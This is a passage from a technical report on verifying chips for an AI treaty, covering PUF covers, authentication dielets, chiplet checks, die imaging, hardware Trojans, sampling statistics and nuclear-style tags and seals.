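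All of this depends on an honest enrolment. If the tester's operator records the response of an impostor die in place of the real one, every later check will confirm the impostor. Commercial designers usually avoid this problem by assuming an honest factory. For example, *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) describes older tamper protection as starting once a device leaves "a trusted manufacturing site". Two rivals have no such site, but they could each connect their own recorder to the probe station, then choose some dies at random and read them again on a tester that the other side supplied. They would also have to watch the wafers jointly from the fab to the probe station, or someone could swap a die before its response was recorded.

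### Covers and coatings that the chip measures

A PUF on the die identifies the die but does not change if somebody opens the package, adds a wire and closes it again. One remedy is to make part of the package a second PUF that the chip reads from the inside.

An early version, the coating PUF, dates from about 2006. The manufacturer spreads a protective material with random properties over the chip, which measures the coating electrically and derives a key from the result. Drilling or dissolving the coating changes the measurement, so the chip can no longer recover the key. This is the closest published idea to tying a die to its own package. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues object in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019) that it requires costly custom versions of every chip on a board and does nothing about attacks while the chip is running. The first objection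 matters less for a treaty, which would need a custom chip anyway.

Their own design protects a whole circuit board. The cover is a flexible printed circuit, 140 millimetres on each side, with a fine mesh of 16 by 16 electrodes. A measuring circuit underneath first checks for broken or shorted tracks, then measures 128 tiny differences in capacitance between the electrodes. These differences vary from cover to cover because of manufacturing, and the circuit turns them into a key that unlocks the device's data. The cover needs no battery, whereas conventional covers need power from the day they leave the factory, and their makers typically ship them by priority freight in insulated boxes with gel packs.

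Immler and colleagues made and measured 115 covers. One careful reading took 384 milliseconds, and the circuit used 0.6 watts. Reading 10,000 covers one after another would take a little over an hour.

They then attacked several covers with a drill. A hole 0.3 millimetres wide always cut at least one electrode in each direction, which should shift at least 23 of the 128 values and leave the attacker missing about 80 bits of the key. In one test, 47 values shifted. Repairing the cut electrodes left fewer values wrong. After a 5-millimetre hole was repaired with thin copper wire, 18 values were still wrong. After a repaired 0.3-millimetre hole, only 8 were wrong, or about 28 bits, which a computer could guess by brute force. In both cases a second, coarser capacitance measurement would still have detected the attack. Two- and three-dimensional X-rays showed the mesh clearly but gave no useful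 information about the values.

These are good results for a prototype, but the people who designed the cover also chose the attacks, and they write that they lacked the tools for one of the more advanced attacks. They also helped the attacker, for instance by making part of the 5-millimetre repair from the inside before fitting the cover, and by switching off the check for broken tracks. A state attacker would not get that help but would have better tools.

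Error correction is the weak point in all such designs, because the code that corrects for noise and ageing will also correct for some of the damage from a drill. Maringer and Hiller calculated how large a cover must be to resist an attacker who destroys part of the response, reads the rest and knows the helper data. In one practical case, the designer needs at least 459 measuring cells, at 3 bits per cell, for an attack to take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, the usual standard for a strong key. They show that 1,400 cells are enough for the same security when each cell has an 18 per cent chance of being destroyed, or a 36 per cent chance if the attacker can take analogue readings. The 2019 cover had 128 cells but drew more than 3 bits from each, so the comparison is rough. They also prove that one existing implementation must either leak information through its helper data or be insecure in some other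 way.

The verification chip could combine its die's response and its cover's response into a single key. Moving the die to another package, or putting another die under the same cover, would destroy the key. No one has come closer to physically binding a die to its package. However, a chip that no one has tampered with can also lose its key if its cover ages badly. Maringer and Hiller give typical targets of one failed key recovery per million or per billion attempts. If all 10,000 chips restarted once a day, the first target would allow about four failures a year and the second about one every 270 years. A second attempt might succeed, but the treaty's parties would need an agreed explanation for chips that still failed.

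A cover also has no fingerprint until the plant fits it, so it needs its own enrolment after assembly. Between wafer probe and that enrolment, only the die's PUF and the people present can reveal a swap. If a dishonest worker adds a component before the plant fits the cover, the cover will protect that component too.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which considers PUF enclosures for AI treaty hardware, raises two more problems. Recovering the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless faster sensors run as well. The key passes through wires and registers while the chip uses it, and an attacker might read it there with fine probes or a laser. The report concludes that state attackers can likely defeat the best enclosures available today, though it finds the cost per device hard to estimate. That cost matters to an inspector with a thousand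 chips in the field, because a host could not forge reports for a whole data centre with a method that takes weeks of laboratory work per chip.

### A tiny chip inside the package

The US military has tried a different way to identify packages. In February 2014, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked companies to develop an authentication chip 100 micrometres on each side, called a dielet, for its SHIELD programme (DARPA 2014). Over the previous two years, more than a million suspect parts had been linked to known supply-chain problems.

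The research institute SRI International built a working version. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, 2018) describes a dielet 30 micrometres thick, made by TSMC on a 28-nanometre process. It has no battery or wires and takes its power by radio from a reader held near the package. The reader sends a random challenge, the dielet encrypts it with a secret key, and a remote server with the same key checks the result. The exchange takes one or two seconds. SRI put a dielet into a small well in a 228-lead package that also held a commercial programmable chip, and the check passed.

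A dielet costs less than one cent, according to AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, while existing security devices start at 25 cents. Dielets for the whole treaty batch would cost less than $100, so nearly all the expense would come from adapting the package and having people watch.

DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* describes SHIELD's goal as making counterfeiting too complex and slow to be cost-effective. That would deter criminals who relabel old chips, but a state trying to cheat on an AI treaty would not care about the cost of one package. The slides by Bernstein and colleagues list "package compromise" among the threats but report no attempt to remove a dielet or change the chip next to it.

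The dielet is also only weakly tied to the main die. The two have no electrical connection, so a plant could package an impostor die with a genuine dielet and pass the check. Draper, another contractor, worked on the opposite problem, of somebody moving a dielet to another part. *Physical anti-tamper protection and passive sensor technologies* describes components that are electrically robust but physically fragile, presumably so that they break when somebody tries to reuse them.

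Kane, Braun and colleagues explain in *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics* that the manufacturer loads each dielet's 256-bit key at wafer probe and enrols it with the server. Because this key injection leaves a copy of every key on the server, anyone who controls the server could imitate every dielet. SRI's server ran on Amazon's cloud. Each side could add its own dielet and run its own server, but the host would then have a radio chip made by its rival inside the device that watches its AI chips. A shielded data-centre enclosure might reduce that worry, though a host would probably prefer a package with no radio in it.

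SHIELD's designers also considered putting the dielet's circuit on the main die, on a spare connection pad. Nobody could then swap one without the other. But the circuit would do the same job as an identity key on the die, and would no longer provide any evidence about the package.

A chain of custody is much easier to keep for a treaty batch, which fits in one box and passes through one or two plants, than for most products. Bernstein and colleagues argue that it is unworkable in today's supply chains, and give the example of a Joint Strike Fighter part that changes hands 15 times before installation. That is a fair point about a jet with parts from all over the world, but the parties to a treaty could use both custody and electronic identity.

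### Chiplets that check each other

In a package with several dies, someone has to confirm that each chiplet is the one its vendor supplied. The firm that assembles the package, called the integrator, could do this, but treaty inspectors worry that the integrator itself can't be trusted. *SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid and Farheen, 2025) notes that earlier schemes rely on either a dedicated security chiplet or changes to the circuit's timing, and assume the integrator is honest. Those schemes also expose each chiplet's signature, the value that identifies it, to the other vendors, who could then copy it.

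One proposal uses multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. One input is the chiplet's signature on record, and the other is a fresh reading from the chiplet. The calculation runs on scrambled values, and its output shows whether the two match. The integrator learns whether the chiplet is genuine, but nothing that would help it make a convincing fake. The design needs no dedicated security chiplet.

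*AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) aims to stop chiplet substitution, among other threats. It spreads the calculation over several of the integrator's own chiplets, arranged as a tree, so that security doesn't depend on any single chiplet. *InterPUF* moves the fingerprint into the interposer, using PUFs based on tiny differences in signal delay along the wiring. Its evidence comes from a circuit design and simulations, and it reports that the method scales efficiently with the number of chiplets.

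The interposer fingerprint is the more interesting idea for spotting package tampering, because a dishonest assembly house would change the wires between dies. A new tap on the interposer would not affect a chiplet's own PUF, but it might shift the delay measured along a wire between dies. Whether the shift would exceed ordinary noise is an open question, and probably depends on how close the tap is to the measured path.

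Multi-party computation might also be useful for the simple verification chip. The host and the inspector could each hold a share of every enrolled response, with neither share revealing anything alone, and run the comparison jointly after packaging. Neither side could then load the recorded bits into an impostor. Someone would still have to split the responses at wafer probe without keeping a copy, but this enrolment problem would be smaller than if both parties held the complete file.

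All these schemes confirm only identity. A genuine chiplet that contains a Trojan passes, and so does a genuine chiplet with a tapped wire next to it, unless the tap disturbs something the scheme measures.

### Making the interposer the trusted part

Some designers accept that they can't trust every chiplet and try to limit what a bad one can do. Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), in *2.5D Root of Trust*, assume that the chiplets contain Trojans or run malicious code, so they route all traffic between chiplets through an active interposer made by a trusted fab. The interposer's interfaces attach a fixed identity number to every message and pass each chiplet only the messages addressed to it. Monitors in the interposer also check each request to shared memory against rules for which addresses each core may use and what data it may write.

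The design they evaluated had 64 small processor cores on four chiplets, plus four memory chiplets. In simulation, the monitors blocked one core's attempt to overwrite another core's result, and its later attempt to write a secret key to a forbidden part of memory. Similar rules should also stop the Trojan that Chacon and colleagues simulated, which took over another program's data.

The table shows what the security features cost in the simulated layout, compared with the same system without them.

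| Measure | Without the features | With them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 266.4 mW | 300.9 mW | +12.95% |
| Area of logic cells | 24.6 mm² | 26.8 mm² | +9.18% |
| Longest signal delay | 9.72 ns | 9.83 ns | +1.13% |
| Total wire length | 30.5 m | 40.5 m | about +33% |

The interposer did not have to grow, because the chiplets on top of it determine its size. Most of the overheads rose roughly in proportion when Nabeel and colleagues doubled the number of rules, so a system with many programs and many secrets would have considerably higher overhead. They did not build the chip, and they had to leave out some memory protections because their 90-nanometre process had no memory blocks. The cores were also tiny, and an AI accelerator moves far more data between its dies, so its overhead could be quite different.

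Under a treaty, this design would make a swapped chiplet matter less, because the substitute gets only the access that the rules give it, even if nobody notices the swap. But the design still requires trust in the plant. Nabeel and colleagues require a trusted party to make the interposer and the same or another trusted party to assemble the package, and they suggest in-house or certified domestic packaging. They also assume that the finished system runs in a trusted place, and they exclude physical attacks by malicious end users. Under a treaty, the end user is the host, which has the package in its own building and may want to cheat.

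## What can imaging show, and how many chips must be examined?

Inspectors need pictures to find changes that an identity check misses, such as a second chip wired to the enrolled die or a wire cut after enrolment. An ordinary X-ray machine could photograph all 10,000 verification chips in a day or two. The most detailed method takes a day or more per chip and destroys the chip, so inspectors could use this method only on a sample.

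The table lists the main methods, roughly from the least detailed to the most.

| Method | Finest detail | Time | Does the chip survive? | Tampering it can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain X-ray | A few micrometres | Seconds per chip | Yes | Added components and wires, a die of the wrong size |
| Commercial X-ray tomography | 0.3 to 1 micrometre | Minutes to hours per chip | Yes | The same, and changed wiring in the package |
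| Infrared light through the back of the die | About 1 micrometre | Seconds per picture | Yes | A different die, large added circuits |
| X-ray ptychography at a synchrotron | 4 to 15 nanometres | 40 hours for a tiny piece | Usually not | Changes to single wires or transistors in that piece |
| Stripping layers for an electron microscope | A few nanometres | 23 to 53 hours for one layer of a small die | No | A different die, most replaced circuit cells |

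Researchers usually report machine time instead of prices, so machine hours are the best guide to cost. X-ray machines are ordinary factory equipment, and a camera modified to take infrared pictures is cheap. Huang mentions one price, roughly a million dollars for a commercial tool that scans a laser across the back of a die.

### X-rays and infrared light

Because an X-ray shows metal far better than silicon, an inspector would usually spot an added component by its wires. Even if someone hid a thin second die with the same outline directly under the first, its wires would still appear, and an image from the side would show the stack. If imaging each chip took 10 seconds, including handling, the whole batch would take about 28 hours.

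Packaging plants already use X-rays to look for faults. According to a 2021 article in the trade magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis, X-ray and optical inspection have become much better at finding voids, faulty solder bumps, bad wiring and foreign material in advanced packages, but stacked packages remain very difficult to inspect because they have so many layers and parts. A year later, Khan, Xi and Asadizanjani wrote in the same magazine that inspectors of interposers still need a tool that shows both structure and material. Terahertz waves, which lie between microwaves and infrared light, might do this, but the signal is noisy and each measurement takes an extremely long time. These limits are another reason to prefer the package with one die and 64 wires.

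Tomography combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional model, as a hospital CT scanner does. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives the resolution of commercial tools as 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. That is fine enough to follow every wire in the example package, but much too coarse for most of the wiring on a modern die.

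Researchers at NIST have built a finer instrument that fits in a laboratory. A beam of electrons hits a thin layer of platinum on the chip itself and produces X-rays in a spot about 100 nanometres wide. In *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023) used it to image a chip from a 130-nanometre process without cutting the region of interest out of the larger circuit. With a better detector, Fonseca and colleagues then imaged wires 160 nanometres wide at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres, covering about 1,200 cubic micrometres in just over 10 hours. The earlier detector had needed about 240 hours for the same region, and they estimate that the new one could have produced a comparable picture in less than two.

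Imaging is getting faster, but each scanned region is tiny. A die 2 millimetres on each side with circuitry 3 micrometres thick has about 12 million cubic micrometres to scan, or 10,000 such regions. Scanning them all would take 11 years at 10 hours per region and more than two years at two hours. The method would also destroy the chip, because the NIST team ground away all but six of its sample's circuit layers and thinned the silicon behind them to 8.6 micrometres.

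Infrared light can image the die quickly without grinding. Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, and an ordinary digital camera can still detect some of that light with its infrared filter removed. Huang shines the light through the back of the die and photographs the light reflected by the metal nearest the transistors. At 1,000 nanometres the camera has about a tenth of its peak sensitivity, and 0.3 millimetres of silicon lets about a tenth of the light through. The signal is therefore about 100 times weaker than in a normal photograph, so Huang uses brighter lamps and exposures of several seconds.

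Each pixel in his pictures covers 1.13 to 1.86 micrometres. A logic gate on a 28-nanometre chip is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so individual gates blur together, but a viewer can count the memory blocks, data converters, and input and output circuits. That should expose a substitute die with a different layout.

To detect smaller changes, Huang would combine imaging with a self-test of the chip. A chip could cheat on the test with extra circuitry, but this circuitry would have to be large if the right answer depends on enough of the chip's internal state. Huang estimates that on a 28-nanometre chip, a few bits of state would require an attacker to alter several square micrometres, which would visibly change how the light scatters. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and reports no trial on a chip containing a Trojan.

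The method works only if the package leaves the back of the die bare, as many phone chip packages do. In the example package, the back of the die sits on adhesive and metal, with epoxy around it. The parties would have to choose a different package or take the pictures before die attachment, which is also before most of the opportunities for tampering.

### Ptychography at a synchrotron

A synchrotron is a ring-shaped particle accelerator, the size of a large building, that produces very bright X-rays. In ptychography, researchers move a narrow X-ray beam across a sample in overlapping steps and record the pattern of scattered X-rays at each one. A computer then calculates which structure would have produced all the patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

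*High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits* reports that in 2017 a team working at the Swiss Light Source imaged chips of known and unknown design at a resolution of 14.6 nanometres. The method is non-destructive in that the X-rays leave the imaged piece whole. But Robinson (2017), in *Ptychographic x-ray tomography of integrated circuits in three dimensions with high resolution*, describes a sample about 10 micrometres across that the team had taken from a processor, which probably could not be used afterwards.

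By 2024 the Swiss team had improved the resolution to 4 nanometres on a commercial chip made with a 7-nanometre process. The beam wobbles slightly, which blurs long exposures, so the team took several short exposures at each position and corrected for the wobble before adding them up. Physics Today (2024) reported that the image took 40 hours of measurement and that an upgrade of the synchrotron could in theory cut this to one hour.

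The team measured about 14,000 resolution elements per second. If each one is a cube 4 nanometres on a side, a whole die of 2 by 2 millimetres would take more than 400 years at that speed, and about 10 years at 40 times that speed. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), the team writes that such methods are too slow for inspecting chips on a large scale. It is working on ways to scan faster with a lower dose, which would also reduce X-ray damage to the chip. Holler (2026), a member of the same team, describes a beamline rebuilt after the upgrade, with new optics for this kind of imaging and a fast shutter to cope with the stronger X-rays.

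An experiment at the DESY research centre in Hamburg used a chip more like the one a treaty would need, an ordinary microcontroller made in a 40-nanometre process. *BeST* (2026) reports that researchers imaged part of the chip in three-dimensional pixels 8.8 nanometres on a side. They first had to expose the die and thin it from the back.

Ptychography would be most useful to inspectors on a small area that they already had a reason to examine. They might use it to image the random-number generator or a tamper sensor on a few sacrificed chips, or to settle a dispute about an anomaly in another image. Both sides could attend the measurement, but few countries have a suitable synchrotron, and each side might object to using the other's.

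### Stripping the die for an electron microscope

An electron microscope shows only a surface, so technicians have to remove everything that covers the circuits. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports the best public test of how well this method finds tampering, using chips from four generations of manufacturing. Each chip consists of cells, standard building blocks that perform simple logic functions.

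A red team secretly made ten changes to the design file for each chip, so that the file no longer matched the silicon. This imitated a Trojan without the expense of manufacturing altered chips. Four of the ten imitated extra cells, and six imitated swapping one kind of cell for another. Across all the chips, the 40 changes affected about 0.001 per cent of the 3.4 million cells. The blue team removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer, and used software to compare every cell with the file.

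Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, later analysed the same pictures with a different method. They compared the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connections in each cell, but only for the replaced cells. The table gives the results of both studies.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
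| Added cells found, 2023 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells, 2023 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found, 2023 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells, 2023 | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Replaced cells found, 2026 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells, 2026 | 30 | More than 5,000 | 16 | 91 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

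The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. Dust or debris caused 161 of its roughly 500 false alarms, so cleaner samples would reduce them. The 2026 method found all the replaced cells, but bright spots in the 65-nanometre pictures produced thousands of false alarms. Dorschel and colleagues' results show that their method reduced false alarms on two of the four chips, not three as they write, since the number also rose slightly on the 40-nanometre chip.

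These numbers are good for so few changes, and they imply that an impostor die with a different layout would be obvious. They are less reassuring about an edited die, because the team photographed only the lowest layer, which shows which cells are there but not how the metal above connects them. Technicians would miss a wire cut or joined higher up unless they photographed the upper layers too, which would multiply the work. Preparing a sample also removes its package, so inspectors should X-ray it first.

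The red team placed its changes at random, but a real attacker would choose the locations more carefully. Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells that do opposite things but have identical via patterns when seen from the back. There were five such pairs in the 28-nanometre cell library and one each at 90 and 40 nanometres. They then designed, but did not manufacture, an altered version of Ibex, the open-source processor that OpenTitan also uses. Replacing two cells with their lookalikes at 28 nanometres was enough to switch off the processor's separation between ordinary and privileged software.

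Designers can bar lookalike cells with little effect on a chip's size, speed or power use if they do so before the wafers are made. When Dorschel and colleagues barred all such cells from a 28-nanometre design, the chip grew by 0.013 per cent, slowed by 0.047 per cent and used 0.022 per cent more power. An attacker could still put a lookalike cell into the chip, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. A treaty chip should follow this rule.

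### Trojans in the doping

A Trojan can also leave the shape of every cell unchanged. In 2013 Becker, Regazzoni, Paar and Burleson described one that alters only the doping of a few transistors in a random-number generator modelled on Intel's. The generator still passed its built-in self-test, but an attacker could guess its output much more easily.

Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed in 2014 that electron microscopes can reveal differences in doping, so Huang was too pessimistic in thinking that even these microscopes would miss such changes. Doing this for a whole chip is much harder. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) calls detection possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice, above all for large designs on the latest processes. Dorschel and colleagues also expect uniformly good images of this kind across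 an entire die to be costly and hard to get. Inspectors could still use the technique on a few sensitive circuits, such as the random-number generator.

The accepted wafers contain no altered doping or swapped lookalike cells, but an impostor die from a second fab could contain either. If its maker copied the agreed layout closely enough, microscope images might match the design, and only the PUF record taken at wafer probe would reveal the substitution.

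### The gap between checking and use

Even a perfect image shows only what a chip was like when it was imaged. Huang calls this problem "time of check versus time of use", a term from software security. A chip's owner has to send it to the Swiss Light Source for imaging and get it back, and somebody could swap it on the way. Huang calls this an "evil courier" attack.

When a chip returns from imaging, reading its PUF would reveal a swapped die, and a fresh X-ray would reveal an added component. It would be simpler never to use a chip that has left for imaging, which inspectors have to accept anyway when the method is destructive.

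A sample is evidence about the other chips only if nobody has changed them since it was drawn. If inspectors drew their sample at the packaging plant and someone then swapped a reel on its way to the data centre, their images would not reveal the swap. They would learn more from chips drawn on arrival, and more still from chips already in service, which could also show what the host had done to them. But chips in service already hold keys, and a laboratory that takes a chip apart might extract its key, so the parties should remove the key from the registry before the chip goes to the laboratory.

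The choice of chips must also be unpredictable, because a host that knew which chips would go to the laboratory could make sure they were good ones. Each side could write down a secret number and give the other a sealed copy. Both would then reveal their numbers and use the sum to pick the chips. Each side should also take its own sample to its own laboratory, because a dishonest laboratory could photograph a genuine chip and claim that it came from the sample.

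Infrared inspection largely avoids the gap because it works on a chip already mounted on its circuit board. An inspector could photograph the chip in the data centre without sending it away, if the host allowed a camera that close.

### How many chips to sample

Suppose *k* of the 10,000 chips are bad and inspectors examine a random fraction *p* of the batch. Each bad chip is left out of the sample with probability 1 − *p*. All of them are left out with probability about (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, assuming an inspector always recognises a bad chip.

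If inspectors recognise an examined bad chip only with probability *d*, the chance of catching one becomes 1 − (1 − *pd*)ᵏ, so halving *d* roughly doubles the sample they need. The table shows how many chips they must examine for a 95 per cent chance of catching one. The last column is based on perfect recognition and 36 hours per chip on one microscope, which is how long one layer of the 28-nanometre chip took in the 2023 study.

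| Bad chips in the batch | Sample if recognition is perfect | Sample if half are recognised | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 (0.3%) | 60 (0.6%) | 45 days |
| 100 | 295 (3%) | 590 (6%) | 15 months |
| 10 | 2,589 (26%) | 5,177 (52%) | Nearly 11 years |
| 1 | 9,500 (95%) | Impossible | 39 years |

Ten microscopes could examine 295 chips in about six weeks, which two governments could easily afford. But nobody would destroy a quarter of the batch to find ten bad chips. If a change shows up on an X-ray, inspectors can check every chip and are unlikely to miss even a single bad one.

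The formula for imperfect recognition treats misses as independent, but a cheat would probably make the same change to every bad chip. If the method cannot show that change at all, *d* is zero for the whole batch and examining more chips won't help. Lookalike cells pose this problem. Using two different methods on a moderate sample would therefore be better than using one method on a very large sample.

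False alarms add to the work. The best result at 28 nanometres was 91 per chip, and at that rate a sample of 295 chips would produce almost 27,000. An engineer who needed a minute for each would spend about 450 hours on them. Comparing chips would speed this up, because dust lands in a different place on every chip, while a deliberate change would probably be in the same place on every altered chip. The parties would have to agree in advance on who makes the final judgement, because each unresolved alarm might look like an accusation.

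Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, suggest sampling about one finished device in 1,000. Testers would first try unusual inputs and check that the device disables itself when someone tampers with it. They would then image the chip in detail, perhaps for only some of the sampled devices to save money. In a footnote, they calculate that an attacker who tries to slip in 1,000 compromised devices has a 63 per cent chance of being caught at this stage. The figure is right (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.632), but the footnote wrongly describes the formula as the chance that none of the bad devices is sampled, which is about 37 per cent.

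The rate of one in 1,000 suits a production run of millions much better than a small batch. The chance of finding a bad chip depends mainly on how many chips are examined and what share are bad, and very little on the size of the batch. If a tenth of the chips are bad, a sample of 30 finds one with a probability of about 95 per cent, whether the batch has 10,000 chips or 10 million. At one in 1,000, inspectors would take only 10 chips from the example batch of 10,000. They would have a 10 per cent chance of finding a bad chip if a cheat had planted 100, and a 1 per cent chance if the cheat had planted 10. If they imaged only one of the 10 sampled chips in detail, the imaging would usually find no bad chip even if the batch had 1,000.

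### How many bad chips a cheat would need

Aarne and Petrie write that an attacker trying to get around rules on developing AI would have to compromise many chips. Breaking rules on the use or fine-tuning of a model might take only a few, and stealing a powerful model might take just one. An undeclared off switch would also have to be in many chips to do serious damage, if each chip could stop only the hardware next to it.

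Suppose a host wants to hide what one cluster is doing. The cluster is watched by 100 verification chips from a batch of 10,000, and a single honest chip could expose it. If the host can decide which chips go there, it needs 100 bad ones, and a 3 per cent sample of the batch will probably include at least one. If the chips are assigned at random, the host has to corrupt almost the entire batch. Even with 9,900 bad chips, the chance that all 100 in the cluster are bad is only about 37 per cent, and inspectors who examined two or three chips would almost certainly discover the fraud.

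Sampling is much weaker against an inspector that wants to spy, because one bad chip beside the right model may be enough. Assigning chips to positions at random helps the host here too. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 positions are worth spying on. A single bad chip has a 1 per cent chance of ending up in one of them, so the inspector would have to plant about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of success. If the host examined 100 of its own chips, it would have the same 95 per cent chance of finding a bad one. An inspector that accepted a 10 per cent chance of success would need only about 10 bad chips, and the host would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding one. Examining 300 chips would raise that to about 26 per cent.

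Aarne and Petrie recommend random assignment for a similar reason, so that nobody who compromised a batch could predictably buy all of it. Random assignment protects the inspector only while the chips stay where they were assigned, and the host has them in its own building. Someone would need to be able to check later that each position still holds the chip assigned to it.

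## Can arms-control tags and seals protect a chip package?

Nuclear inspectors often have to check that nobody has swapped or opened a missile, a bomb or a drum of uranium since their last visit. They use tags to show that an item is the same one as before, and seals to show whether anybody has opened it. Inspectors read both from the outside, whereas some chip covers are measured by the chip inside them.

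Tags matter most when a treaty limits a weapon without banning it, because an inspector who finds a missile has to know whether it is one of those allowed. If every permitted missile carries a tag that nobody can copy or move, a missile without one is evidence of cheating. American laboratories developed several tags around 1990 for START, the treaty that cut the long-range nuclear arsenals of the United States and the Soviet Union. Because a host may object to anything attached to a warhead, Sandia National Laboratories also proposed a "buddy tag" that stays apart from the weapon. *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept*, by DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, later revisited the idea. A separate tag is enough for counting weapons, but a verification chip needs a tag attached to it because inspectors have to confirm that it is one particular chip.

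Civilian nuclear inspections rely more on seals. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether countries divert nuclear material to weapons, seals containers, hatches and its own cameras. After measuring a container's contents once, inspectors can check the seal instead of measuring again. They call this continuity of knowledge. Scher and Thiergart apply the same logic to AI chips, which inspectors would locate once and then monitor with cameras or on-chip mechanisms.

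### How an inspector reads them

Sandia designed the **reflective particle tag** for treaty-limited weapons. An inspector spreads clear resin full of hematite flakes, a shiny iron mineral, on the item and hardens it with an ultraviolet lamp. The flakes are about 80 micrometres across and settle at random angles. *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags* (Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, 2014) describes the standard reader, which locks onto a frame around the tag, lights the resin from four directions in turn and photographs it each time. Only flakes within about one degree of the required tilt reflect light into the camera, so each lamp produces a different pattern of bright dots. On the next visit the inspector takes the same four pictures, and software compares them with the originals. According to *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*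 (Tolk, 1992), Sandia meant the tag to resist copying and transfer even if a very determined adversary had it for years.

In 1989, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory began work on an ultrasonic method of identifying an item without attaching anything to it. A reading device sends sound waves into the surface through a gel and forms an image from the echoes of tiny irregularities in the material below. The laboratory demonstrated the method on an American MX missile, a Soviet SS-20 and a cruise missile, and delivered a reader to a Russian nuclear institute in 1998. *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Nuclear Disarmament* (Good, Simpkins and colleagues, 2003) reports a test on inert B61 bombs at Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas. The software compares two images and gives a score from about 0 for the same item to about 1 for different items, treating anything under 0.6 as a match. Plant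 staff chose one of five bombs, covered its label and moved it out of sight of the others. The reader identified the bomb, and all ten comparisons were correct.

The report's summary gives only that result. In a trial the day before, the reader also identified the right bomb, but it failed to match the genuine bomb in two of four comparisons. Over both trials, it matched the genuine bomb in four of six comparisons and never matched another bomb to it. A threshold of 0.75 would have removed both errors, though a good threshold is easy to choose after seeing the scores.

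**Loops and caps.** The IAEA has used its traditional seal, which is about the size of a coin, since the 1960s. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* describes a wire that encircles the item and passes through a brass base, onto which the inspector snaps a copper cap. The cap and base have unique markings on the inside. At the next inspection, the inspector checks the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal to Vienna, where staff open it and compare the markings with earlier images. The IAEA verified over 17,000 passive seals in 2021. Heidi Smartt of Sandia told Nuclear Engineering International that the metal costs perhaps a dollar, but that the agency needs about two staff to examine the returned seals and their judgement is fairly subjective.

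Inspectors can check newer IAEA seals on site instead of sending them to Vienna. One type, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, has etched patterns that the inspector photographs when fitting the seal and again at each visit. According to the IAEA's *New Seals to Verify the Use of Nuclear Material and Technology*, the device that reads the seal also records who checked it, where and when. Another type, called COBRA, uses a cable of many optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shone through the cable forms a unique pattern. The IAEA deploys about 2,000 COBRA seals a year, typically alongside a metal cap seal, so that the item is still protected if one seal fails.

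### What Los Alamos found

The most thorough public tests of seals come from a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory led by Roger Johnston. An early study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, covered 79 types, including some in use or under consideration for nuclear security, and the team defeated all of them. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) demonstrated 289 attacks, at least one for each seal tested. Expensive seals did barely better than cheap ones. *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reported that the team had by then studied 244 types and 393 attacks. One person with simple tools needed 1.4 minutes on average, and half the attacks took 43 seconds or less.

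Defeating a seal, in Johnston's sense, means getting past it without an inspector noticing, so cutting it off doesn't count. The results therefore depend partly on inspection. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, writes that a seal's effectiveness "depends critically on its use protocol", which includes everything people do with it, from buying and storing it to fitting it, examining it, keeping records and training inspectors. He argues that defeating a seal is mainly a matter of fooling people, even when a machine reads it. A plain seal that a trained inspector compares closely with a photograph could protect an item better than an electronic one that somebody glances at.

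The team did not conclude that seals are useless. Los Alamos National Laboratory pointed out that a defeated seal does not mean a whole security programme has failed. Johnston also thinks cheap changes to a seal, or how people use it, nearly always make tampering much easier to detect, but the 2002 study found that users almost never adopted them. He warns against asking whether a seal has "passed" an assessment, because he thinks an assessment that finds no weaknesses has been done badly. Treaty drafters would make this mistake if they listed approved seals and never had them tested again.

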